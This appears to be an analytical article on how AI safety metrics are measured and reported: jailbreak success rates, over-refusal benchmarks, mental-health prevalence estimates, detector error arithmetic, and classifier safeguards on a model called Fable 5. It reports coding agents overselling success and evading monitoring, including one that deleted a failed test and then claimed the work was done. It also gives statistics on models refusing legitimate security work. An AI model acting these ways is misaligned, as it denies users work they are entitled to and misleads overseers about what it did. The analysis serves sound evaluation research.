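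Part of the reason is that the users in these tests are persistent. Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, objectives and tactics for each simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 then writes that user's messages. Another reason is that "appropriate" is a broader standard than "harmless". In its written review, for example, Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Opus 5 less often tells distressed users it will always be available, while acknowledging that such promises don't typically help anyone harm themselves.

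A simulated user also makes it harder to keep the test fixed. If the simulator reacts to the model's responses, two models may get different messages from the second turn onwards, even with the same persona and simulator. Anthropic also updates the scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 5, it revised its multi-turn tests to keep up with new forms of misuse, and for Opus 5 it added a set on election integrity.

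OpenAI also has a multi-turn test suite, called Production Benchmarks. Despite the name, its scores would describe ordinary use of ChatGPT only if the test conversations were a random sample of real ones, and those in OpenAI's self-harm tests were not.

### Gaps that run in both directions

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compared 15 models on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It measured the attack success rate, so lower is better. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.74% with one turn and 24.68% with several, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 18.10% and 73.35%. For eight of the models, the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

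These figures come from an AI security vendor, which has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But not every model was more vulnerable in the multi-turn test, and Amazon's Nova Lite was 34.74 points *less* vulnerable.

If the multi-turn test opened with the same requests as the single-turn test and counted any harmful response as a success for the attacker, extra turns could not lower the success rate, apart from random variation. The 35-point fall therefore means that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. They may use different requests or approaches, or the rule for scoring a conversation may ignore some harmful turns. This also means that GPT-5.4's ninefold increase can't be attributed to the extra turns alone.

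Cisco also found that switching on reasoning lowered the multi-turn success rate of Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 points. Averaging the two settings, as Anthropic does for its API results, would give a figure about 22 points away from the rate users would get with reasoning either on or off.

The models differed most within particular families of attack. In each family, the attacks' success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Cisco points out that a single multi-turn average can hide this variation. The average also depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes with each approach.

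### How the mix of requests sets the score

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each kind of request:

overall rate = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + … + w_k × r_k

Here r_i is the rate on requests of kind i, and w_i is the share of the test that they make up. The evaluator chooses the weights, and they can decide which model comes out ahead. Al Hasan and Biswas measured these over-refusal rates in their audit of 21 open-weight models:

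| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 11.11% |

The two models almost exactly swap places. In a combined score, Teuken looks better if OR-Bench has more than about 51% of the weight, and Llama looks better otherwise. Neither weighting is wrong, but someone who saw only the combined score couldn't tell that the order depended on the weighting.

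The same problem arises when the groups being compared have different mixes of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas studied whether models refuse more often when a prompt concerns a particular demographic group. In the test data, some groups appear in toxic prompts more often than other groups do, and models refuse toxic prompts more often. A group could therefore have a high refusal rate only because more of its prompts are toxic.

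Their composition adjustment gives every group the same mix. For a group C, it takes the refusal rate on that group's benign prompts and the rate on its toxic prompts, and weights them by the benign and toxic shares of the whole test set:

adjusted rate for C = (refusal rate on C's benign prompts × benign share of all prompts) + (refusal rate on C's toxic prompts × toxic share of all prompts)

Δ = observed rate for C − adjusted rate for C

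Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign prompts and 50% of toxic prompts, whichever group they mention. Toxic prompts make up 80% of the prompts about group 1, 40% of the prompts about group 2 and 60% of the whole set.

| | Observed refusal rate | Adjusted refusal rate | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 41% | 32% | +9 points |
| Group 2 | 23% | 32% | −9 points |

The observed rates make the model look much more likely to refuse prompts about group 1, but the difference disappears after the adjustment. Epidemiologists make the same kind of correction, called direct standardisation, when they compare death rates between a town with a young population and one with an old population.

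The effect was much smaller in the real data, where Δ reached 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken. Refusal rates can also differ between groups when all the prompts are benign, so the mix of benign and toxic prompts can't explain the gap. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mention Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mention Latino people, compared with 8.61% of benign prompts overall.

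The adjustment corrects only for the split between toxic and benign prompts. If the toxic prompts about one group are more extreme than those about another, or the benign prompts are more ambiguous, the adjusted rates will still reflect those differences. The same method could also be useful for system cards. If a developer published the rate for every policy area, readers could apply one set of weights to old and new cards, at least for the areas whose prompts hadn't changed.

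### Combining refusals and over-refusals in one number

A weighted average can also combine refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index that does this on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals of harmful requests counted. The index therefore averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals. It draws on five sets of tests.

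Take two invented models. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 88% and answers 94%.

| Weight on refusals : weight on answers | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 : 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 66.7 |
| 3 : 1 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 75.0 |

The choice of weight determines which model scores higher. At 2:1, the two models get the same index score even though A wrongly declines 20% of harmless requests and B only 6%. A hospital and a toy company could reasonably want different weights, and each could apply its own if it had both rates. FORTRESS, the Scale Labs benchmark behind one of the five tests, measures both over-refusal and resistance to misuse, so it provides both numbers.

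The index isn't interchangeable with Anthropic's harmless response rate either. Artificial Analysis counts refusals, while Anthropic also gives credit for a response that engages safely. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a filter may block a request before the model answers, but it runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. Testing them this way is realistic, since someone with bad intentions could do the same. The index therefore compares some models with their filters to others without, whereas Anthropic's card reports results without production safeguards.

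The index currently covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the harmful requests easier to grade, but it leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context.

### What Scale counted when it found 12.2%

Cybersecurity defenders often send ambiguous requests because they need to understand attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, report that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests. The requests came from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

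In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, Campbell (2026) refers to the items as "interactions", prompts and conversations. According to the paper, they are single-turn conversations, each with one prompt and one response, so the rate is 12.2% whichever word is used. It isn't a share of students or teams, and it doesn't show how often a refusal interrupted a longer piece of work.

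The number of different prompts is less clear. Of the three 2024 models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. If each model had answered all 2,390 prompts, the 291 refusals would be 4.1% of 7,170 responses, which is lower than any of the three rates. So 2,390 must be the total number of responses from all three models. If every model got the same prompts, there were only about 800 different ones. If each model got its own prompts, part of the difference in refusal rates could come from the prompts.

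The paper and the post also differ on what counts as a refusal. In the post, Campbell writes that 12.2% were outright refusals and that including vague, unusable answers would raise the figure. In the paper, Campbell and colleagues say they had already combined outright refusals, polite deflections and degraded answers into one category, so by that account the 12.2% includes all three.

The researchers identified refusals by searching for text patterns such as "I'm unable to" and "could be used for". To check the patterns, three of the researchers labeled 200 responses by hand. The patterns flagged 50% of these responses as refusals, while the researchers flagged 35%, and the two sets of labels matched on 80%. The paper concludes that the published rates are upper bounds.

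That conclusion doesn't follow. The paper describes the 200 responses as a random sample, but a random sample of responses with a 12.2% flag rate would contain about 24 flagged ones, not 100. The researchers probably took half the sample from flagged responses and half from the rest. The three percentages imply the following counts:

| | Researchers: refusal | Researchers: not a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
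| Patterns: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Patterns: not a refusal | 5 | 95 |

If the sample was balanced in this way, 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones are real refusals. In the full set, that would be about 189 of the 291 flagged responses and 105 of the 2,099 unflagged ones, for a total of 294, or 12.3%. The false flags and missed refusals almost exactly cancel out, although the estimate of missed refusals is based on only five responses and could easily be off by a factor of two.

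The overall refusal rate here also depends on the mix of tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about reading logs. The same models would have had a lower overall rate in a competition with more log questions.

Campbell and colleagues also found that the models refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorisation, for example by mentioning the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't. But students may mention their authorisation precisely when they are asking for something sensitive, so the two groups could contain different kinds of request. The researchers therefore had a language model remove the authorisation from refused prompts, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

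This is better evidence because the tasks stay the same. But a model's responses vary, so some refused prompts would get an answer the second time even without rewriting. Sending the original wording again as well would show how much of the fall in refusals comes from removing the authorisation.

### Comparing models and estimating frequency

Scale's 12.2% and Opus 5's 0.09% are both shares of legitimate requests that a model refused. The first is about 135 times the second, and newer models are probably part of the reason. The requests, the settings and the method of detecting refusals also differ, so the ratio doesn't measure progress. To measure that, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same requests with the same grader.

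The choice between setups also depends on how common each kind of request is in real use, even when their rates have been compared fairly. With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5 gives harmful responses to 1.46% of harmful test prompts, compared with 3.66% without it, and refuses 0.47% of benign ones, compared with 0.09% without it. To illustrate this trade-off, suppose the test rates carried over to real use, and that 50,000 of every million prompts were benign requests on sensitive subjects.

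| Harmful requests per million prompts | Harmful responses avoided on claude.ai | Extra benign requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 22 | 190 |
| 20,000 | 440 | 190 |

In the top row, the claude.ai setup refuses almost nine more legitimate requests for every harmful response it prevents, while in the bottom row it prevents more than two harmful responses for every extra refusal. The test scores are the same in both rows, so Anthropic would need data on real use to know which row is closer to its situation.

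## Rates estimated from live conversations by automatic detectors

Developers usually estimate how common something is in real use by running an automatic detector over live conversations, because people can't read billions of messages. The detector is typically a language model that judges whether a message or conversation has some property. The share it flags is an estimate of prevalence, and the detector's mistakes can make it too high or too low.

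### OpenAI's figures as people and messages

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation, each as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted them into counts, using OpenAI's totals of about 800 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week.

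| | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) | 9 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

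The criterion for psychosis or mania is the same for users and messages, so the message count can be divided by the user count. This gives 3.2 messages per affected user, out of the 22.5 that the average user sends in a week. The equivalent figure for emotional attachment is 4.5. Rounding makes the first figure very imprecise. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true average could be from about 1.5 to 5.2 messages.

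If each of the 1.8 million messages had come from a different person, 0.225% of users would have been affected instead of 0.07%. So either people who show these signs tend to do so several times a week, or OpenAI counts a user only after more than one flagged message, but it hasn't published its rule for counting users.

It also isn't clear whether OpenAI's "messages" include ChatGPT's replies. Gizmodo's 18 billion are messages sent *to* ChatGPT. If OpenAI's denominator includes replies too, and only users' messages can show the signs, the share of prompts is 0.02% and the weekly count is 3.6 million.

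For suicide, the two figures imply that between 1.2 million and 9 million people, or 0.15% to 1.1% of weekly users, show any sign of suicidal thoughts. The lower bound assumes that everyone OpenAI counted for planning sent at least one message that meets the broader criterion used for messages. The number would reach the upper bound only if each message came from a different person. Because the criteria differ, one count can't be divided by the other.

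Gizmodo writes that the 0.15% of users account for the 0.05% of messages, treating the two suicide figures as describing the same group. It also adds the three user figures to get "nearly three million people", but OpenAI warns in a footnote that some users show signs of more than one type of risk. The sum of 2.96 million is correct only if nobody belongs to two groups, which is unlikely, since someone in a suicidal crisis may also have come to depend on the chatbot. If the two smaller groups fell entirely inside the largest, the total would be 1.2 million.

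### What users write and how the model replies

All six percentages describe what users wrote. OpenAI reports how well ChatGPT replied separately, mostly as relative reductions in the rate of responses that don't fully comply with its desired behaviour ("failures" in the table).

| | Fall in failures, live traffic | Failures on hard test cases, August and October GPT-5 | Fall on the test | Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
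| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 42% |

The first column is closest to what users experienced, but it lacks a base rate. If ChatGPT used to fail on 10% of the 9 million weekly messages about suicide, a 65% reduction would cut weekly failures from 900,000 to 315,000. If it used to fail on 1%, the same reduction would cut them from 90,000 to 31,500.

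A live failure rate also covers only the conversations that the detector finds. If someone hints at suicide so indirectly that the detector misses it, the model is also more likely to miss the hint and reply badly. Neither the old rate nor the new one would include those failures.

The test figures do have a base rate, but OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Such tests can readily show that a new model fixed old failures, but they include few prompts that the old model handled well and the new one handles badly, so they tend to overstate the overall improvement.

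The two documents also describe what seem to be the same scores differently. In the addendum, the October model scores 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance, and the metric is whether the model avoided *disallowed* content. In the post, OpenAI gives 92% and 97%, which match if the last digit is dropped, but calls them compliance with *desired* behaviour. A cold reply that doesn't mention a helpline might be allowed but not desired.

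The post and the addendum report different scores for suicide and self-harm. The post gives the August model 77%, while the addendum gives it 87.4% on one self-harm test and 80.5% on the other. No weighted average of those two scores can be 77%, so the post's figure must come from different cases or a different scoring rule.

The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5. Disagreement among the clinicians may also have made the improvement look smaller. OpenAI reports that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each made independent mistakes on 15% of responses would agree about as often. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 8%, such raters would report a fall from 43% to 20.6%, so an 80% reduction would look like a 52% reduction. The clinicians' disagreements may reflect different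 professional opinions instead of mistakes, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

OpenAI also estimates "over 95% reliability" in long, difficult conversations, but does not say whether this is a percentage of conversations or of responses. If each response independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 40 responses would have a 13% chance of having no failures.

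### How a good detector can be mostly wrong

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The arithmetic needs three quantities. Let π be the prevalence, r the detector's recall (the share of real cases it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). Then:

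flag rate = π × r + (1 − π) × f

precision = π × r ÷ flag rate

OpenAI hasn't published its detector's precision or recall, so the numbers in this example are invented. In it, 100 out of a million messages (0.01%) really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80 of them.

| False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
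| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 0.108% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 0.018% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 80 | 10 | 0.009% | 89% |

The detector in the top row correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless messages, but its flag rate is eleven times the true prevalence. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag 0.01% of messages even if no user showed any signs.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the rates it reports. If its next estimate for psychosis or mania fell from 0.07% of users to 0.05%, it could be because fewer users had these symptoms or because OpenAI had made its detector stricter. Running the old and new detectors on the same week of messages would distinguish the two.

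### Correcting a flag rate

Solving the first formula for π gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

estimated prevalence = (flag rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two automatic judges on the same 400 replies to harmful requests. One is Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and the other runs on a DeepSeek model.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
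| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

If we treat Llama Guard's labels as correct, the DeepSeek judge has a false-positive rate of 3.85% (13 of 338) and a recall of 58.1% (36 of 62). It flagged 49 of the 400 replies, or 12.25%. The correction gives (12.25 − 3.85) ÷ (58.1 − 3.85) = 15.5%, the same share that Llama Guard flagged. The two must match because both error rates come from the same 400 replies. In practice, a developer would measure the error rates on a labeled sample and apply them to the remaining replies.

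The judges agree on 90% of the replies, but a judge that labeled every reply safe would agree with Llama Guard on 84.5%. The DeepSeek judge misses 42% of the replies that Llama Guard flags. It isn't clear that Llama Guard is the more reliable judge, however. With the DeepSeek judge as the reference, Llama Guard wrongly flags 7.4% of safe replies and misses 27% of unsafe ones.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can differ between a test and live traffic even if its error rates stay the same. On these 400 replies, Llama Guard also flagged 73% of the replies that the DeepSeek judge flagged. If only 0.1% of replies in real use were unsafe, the same judge would flag 3.9% of all replies, and about 1.5% of those flags would be correct.

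The correction works poorly when the false-positive rate is close to the flag rate. In the middle row of the earlier table, a flag rate of 0.018%, a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% give an estimated prevalence of 0.01%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.015%, the prevalence is only 0.004%. If the developer mistakenly believes it is 0.02%, the estimate is negative. A developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. At a rate of 0.01%, finding about 100 false positives takes a million labeled harmless messages.

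It is much cheaper to have people read a sample of the flagged messages, which gives the precision directly:

estimated prevalence = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

Recall depends on the cases the detector missed. In the same example, it missed 20 real cases per million messages, so someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages would find an average of 0.2 of these cases. A developer can find more by reading a larger share of the messages that the detector nearly flagged, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But this won't find cases that the detector scores as completely harmless.

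OpenAI calls its figures its "current best estimates" and doesn't say whether it corrected them in either way.

### Errors at the level of users

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent. A user who sends 22.5 messages in a week has a 0.11% chance of at least one false flag:

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^22.5 = 0.11%

Among 800 million users, that is about 900,000 people. One mistake in 20,000 messages is therefore enough to produce a user rate as large as the ones OpenAI published. This error rate is an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's.

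OpenAI's figures for psychosis or mania allow fewer mistakes of this kind. If OpenAI counts every user with at least one flagged message, false positives scattered at random could make up at most 0.0031% of messages, less than a third of the 0.01% it reports for messages. Any more would push the user rate above 0.07%. This limit doesn't apply to false positives concentrated in a few accounts, since a novelist writing a psychotic narrator could set off the detector fifty times and still count as one user.

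The same detector can be fairly precise for messages but much less precise for users. Suppose a million users send 22.5 million messages, and 500 of those users show real signs in four messages each. The detector catches every one, but it also wrongly flags 450 messages (0.002%), each from a different person.

| | Messages | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases flagged | 2,000 | 500 |
| False flags | 450 | 450 |
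| Precision | 82% | 53% |
| True prevalence | 0.0089% | 0.050% |
| Flag rate | 0.0109% | 0.095% |

The flag rate is 22.5% too high for messages and 90% too high for users. The error is larger for users because the 2,000 real cases come from only 500 people, while each false flag comes from a different person.

Missed cases become less of a problem, though. A detector that catches half of the real messages would still catch 94% of people who send four, if its misses were independent. They may not be, because a detector that misses one message due to someone's indirect way of writing may miss all four.

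Counting a user only after two flagged messages reduces false positives. With the 0.005% error rate, the number of people wrongly counted would fall from about 900,000 to about 500. But the count would also miss anyone who mentions suicide only once. Two companies with identical detectors and users could therefore publish very different user rates, depending on which rule they chose.

### Rates per conversation and per session

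*Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of how conversations with Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions, reports rates per conversation. It separates the potential for distortion from "actualized" distortion, where there is evidence that it happened.

| | Share of Claude.ai conversations | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality | 0.076% | |
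| Actualized distortion of beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Actualized distortion of actions | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% would show that 63% of the risky conversations ended badly only if every actualized case came from a conversation with severe potential. Some may have come from conversations with less than severe potential. The same condition applies to dividing OpenAI's suicide figures.

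The intervals are about as wide as sampling error alone would make them in a sample of one to one and a half million conversations, so they don't seem to account for detector error. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.01% of harmless conversations, the rate of correctly flagged conversations would fall from 0.018% to about 0.008%, far outside the interval.

Rates estimated by detectors can also be too low. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people may act on Claude's guidance, regret it later and never return to the conversation to say so. Neither a perfect detector nor a careful human reader would catch those cases, because the evidence isn't in the transcript.

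To give a sense of scale, the study applies its rates to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. This assumes people use the chatbot for the same things as Claude.ai. Software development and similar technical work make up about 40% of Claude.ai interactions and carry very little of this risk. If technical conversations carried none, the rate in all other conversations would be 0.127%. A chatbot with only 5% technical use would then have about 120,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

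Anthropic Insights, a separate research tool, can produce rates per conversation. According to Anthropic's documents, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. The tool then tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions. The answer to a yes-or-no question is the same whether the assistant pushed back once or thirty times. A numeric question about how many times something happened also gives the average number of events per affected conversation, which is one of the averages needed to convert between units.

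Outside researchers have measured prevalence per session. In August 2026, the AI research lab Transluce published a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted an integration test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

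That 2% is about forty times the 0.048% for distorted beliefs, but the two rates measure different behaviours in different units. A coding session can contain hundreds of steps. If each step in a 100-step session independently had a 0.02% chance of a severe problem, about 2% of sessions would contain at least one.

Detector error matters much less at a rate of 2%. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would account for about one in 200 of the flagged sessions, instead of more than half of the flagged conversations. For each behaviour, 2% of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, few enough for people to check them all. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 2% applies to most programmers, who may use coding agents differently from developers who share their sessions publicly and the staff of a lab that studies AI misbehaviour.

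### What the 1% means in Anthropic's self-assessment figures

In October 2026, Anthropic described a detector in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each response, the system prompts Claude with a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

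Business Today reports that self-assessment has been running since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic. Users don't see the assessments, and self-assessment doesn't block anything by itself, unlike Anthropic's real-time safeguards.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of high-priority conversations, and the false-positive rate was 1%. Their opening summary doesn't specify what the 1% is a share of, which affects how many false positives it implies. For example, if the stronger classifier flags 1,000 out of a million conversations with ten responses each, self-assessment catches 780 of those 1,000.

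| If the 1% is a share of | Other conversations flagged |
| --- | --- |
| conversations that the classifier doesn't flag | 9,990 |
| responses in those conversations | 9,990 to 99,900 |
| all conversations that self-assessment flags | 8 |

The first meaning is the usual definition of a false-positive rate, and it fits the 78% and the 94%, both of which are shares of conversations. The second is possible because Claude makes an assessment after every response. If its mistakes were independent, nearly 10% of harmless ten-response conversations would be flagged at least once. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since each assessment covers mostly the same text as the one before. Readers often assume the third meaning, though it isn't what "false-positive rate" normally means, and they would then believe that 99% of flags are right.

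On the usual definition, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful use is. It would be 7% if the stronger classifier flags 0.1% of conversations, 44% if it flags 1%, and 80% if it flags 5%. A low share may be tolerable in a system that ranks conversations for human review, because reviewers can start with the most urgent. It would be a bigger problem if Anthropic published results per user. Someone with 20 harmless conversations in a week would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if false flags are independent across conversations.

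The earlier correction can turn a self-assessment rate into a prevalence estimate. If self-assessment flagged 2% of all conversations, the stronger classifier would flag about (2 − 1) ÷ (78 − 1) = 1.3%. If self-assessment flagged 1%, the estimate would be zero.

The 78% average also does not show how well self-assessment does on less urgent cases. If half of the conversations the classifier flags are high-priority, self-assessment must catch 62% of the rest to reach 78% overall, or 74% if only a fifth are high-priority.

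All of these figures are calculated as if the stronger classifier were always right. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods didn't identify. If the stronger classifier was among those methods, some of the 1% may be real misuse that it missed. In the example with 1,000 flagged conversations, if 5% of the 9,990 "false" positives were really harmful, the share of correct flags would rise from 7% to 12%.

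However, both detectors could miss the same conversations, and the 78% wouldn't show it. This is most likely when a user tries to deceive the model, since a model that has been tricked into helping may also label the conversation safe. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when people try to get around its safeguards.

Anthropic advises other developers to check AI graders against human experts, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. For self-assessment, experts could start with conversations that only one of the two detectors flagged, which would show how many of the supposed false positives are real misuse. To find misuse that both detectors miss, they would also need to read some conversations that neither flagged, including attempts by people hired to deceive the model.

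## Rates at which safeguards block or reroute requests

Some detectors act on what they flag while the user waits for an answer, so their flag rate is also the rate at which users get a refusal or a reply from a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with several such detectors on 9 June 2026 and published a per-session rate and a rate as a share of traffic. Outside testers then measured rates per task and per token.

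### What happens after a flag

Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. The launch announcement lists three areas they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) explains that the result of a flag depends on the product:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. The app tells the user which model answered.
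- In the API, the request fails by default and the developer gets a reason for the refusal. Developers can switch on automatic fallback or write their own.
- In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and developers can't configure it. The software records the switch as an event in the session.

Evaluators using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had to search its logs to find out which model had answered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

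### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves open

Anthropic said that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable sessions "involve no fallback at all". The two statements are equivalent only if every trigger leads to a fallback, and in the API a trigger doesn't lead to a fallback by default.

Suppose safeguards trigger in 32 of 800 app sessions and 20 of 200 API sessions, and none of the API developers has switched on fallback. Safeguards then trigger in 5.2% of all sessions, but only the 32 app sessions, or 3.2% of the total, have a fallback. More than 95% of sessions therefore have no fallback, even though safeguards trigger in more than 5%.

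The announcement leaves several other things open:

- **What a session is.**
- **Whose sessions they were.** The announcement came out on release day, so its "early data" can't describe ordinary public use. The data may come from customers with early access, such as Stripe, which tested Fable on a large codebase. Anthropic could also have run the classifiers on conversations with older models.
- **What the average is over.** It could be a pooled rate for all sessions, or an average over customers, days or products.
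- **How API use counts.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 app sessions trigger a safeguard, and so do 45 of 9,000 API requests. The rate is 5% if Anthropic leaves out the API, and 0.95% if it treats each API request as a session.
- **How far below 5% the rate is.** Both 4.9% and 1% fit the claim.
- **How many of the triggers were mistakes.**

Reading the figure as a share of prompts would usually overstate how often the classifiers flag a prompt, since a session with ten prompts may contain only one flagged prompt.

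The session rate is also not a false-positive rate, although The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* treats it as one. It includes sessions that were correctly flagged. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 400 of 10,000 sessions, a session rate of 4%, and miss nothing harmful. If 40 of the 400 were harmful, the safeguards wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless sessions, and 90% of their flags were mistakes. If 300 were harmful, those figures would be 1.0% and 25%. The headline is even less accurate, because Anthropic gave no figure for how often a greeting triggers the safeguards.

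### Which flags count as mistakes

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifiers intentionally block some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin". The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also protects against some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), because a jailbreak that only slightly shifts what the classifiers allow will usually unlock something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

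So the share of flags that are mistakes depends on what one calls a mistake. Suppose 400 flagged requests break down like this:

| Kind of request | Flags |
| --- | --- |
| Clearly harmful | 20 |
| Dual-use | 180 |
| Probably benign, but inside the safety margin | 180 |
| Benign and outside the margin | 20 |

The share of flags that are mistakes is 5% if a mistake means that the classifier departed from its design, 50% if it means any flag on a benign request, and 95% if it means any flag on a request that isn't clearly harmful. A security researcher who is refused help with legitimate work would probably favour the last definition.

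Anthropic generally uses the middle one and calls flags inside the margin false positives. By that definition, the classifier made a mistake when a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch and got a downgrade to Opus, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. But in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier was therefore doing roughly what Anthropic wanted. (Fable soon answered the question normally.)

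Anthropic defends this by arguing that broad classifiers let it release the model weeks or months earlier, which helped everyone who wasn't asking about biology. It also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. The last argument applies to app users, but not to API developers who haven't set up a fallback.

### 0.03% of traffic and 0.1% of organisations

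*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's description of another safeguard, against requests to help develop frontier language models. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

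Under that estimate, the safeguard could affect a large share of requests from the organisations concerned. If 1,000 organisations each send 100,000 requests, the total is 100 million, and the safeguard affects 0.03% of them, or 30,000. If those 30,000 all come from one organisation (0.1% of the 1,000), the safeguard affects 30% of that organisation's requests.

An organisation that develops AI models probably sends more requests than average. If it sends a million of the 100 million, the safeguard affects 3% of them. In general:

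share of the group's traffic affected = share of all traffic affected ÷ (group's share of organisations × its traffic relative to the average)

"Concentrated in" is also a weaker claim than "confined to", so the table includes a case where the group accounts for only 80% of the affected traffic.

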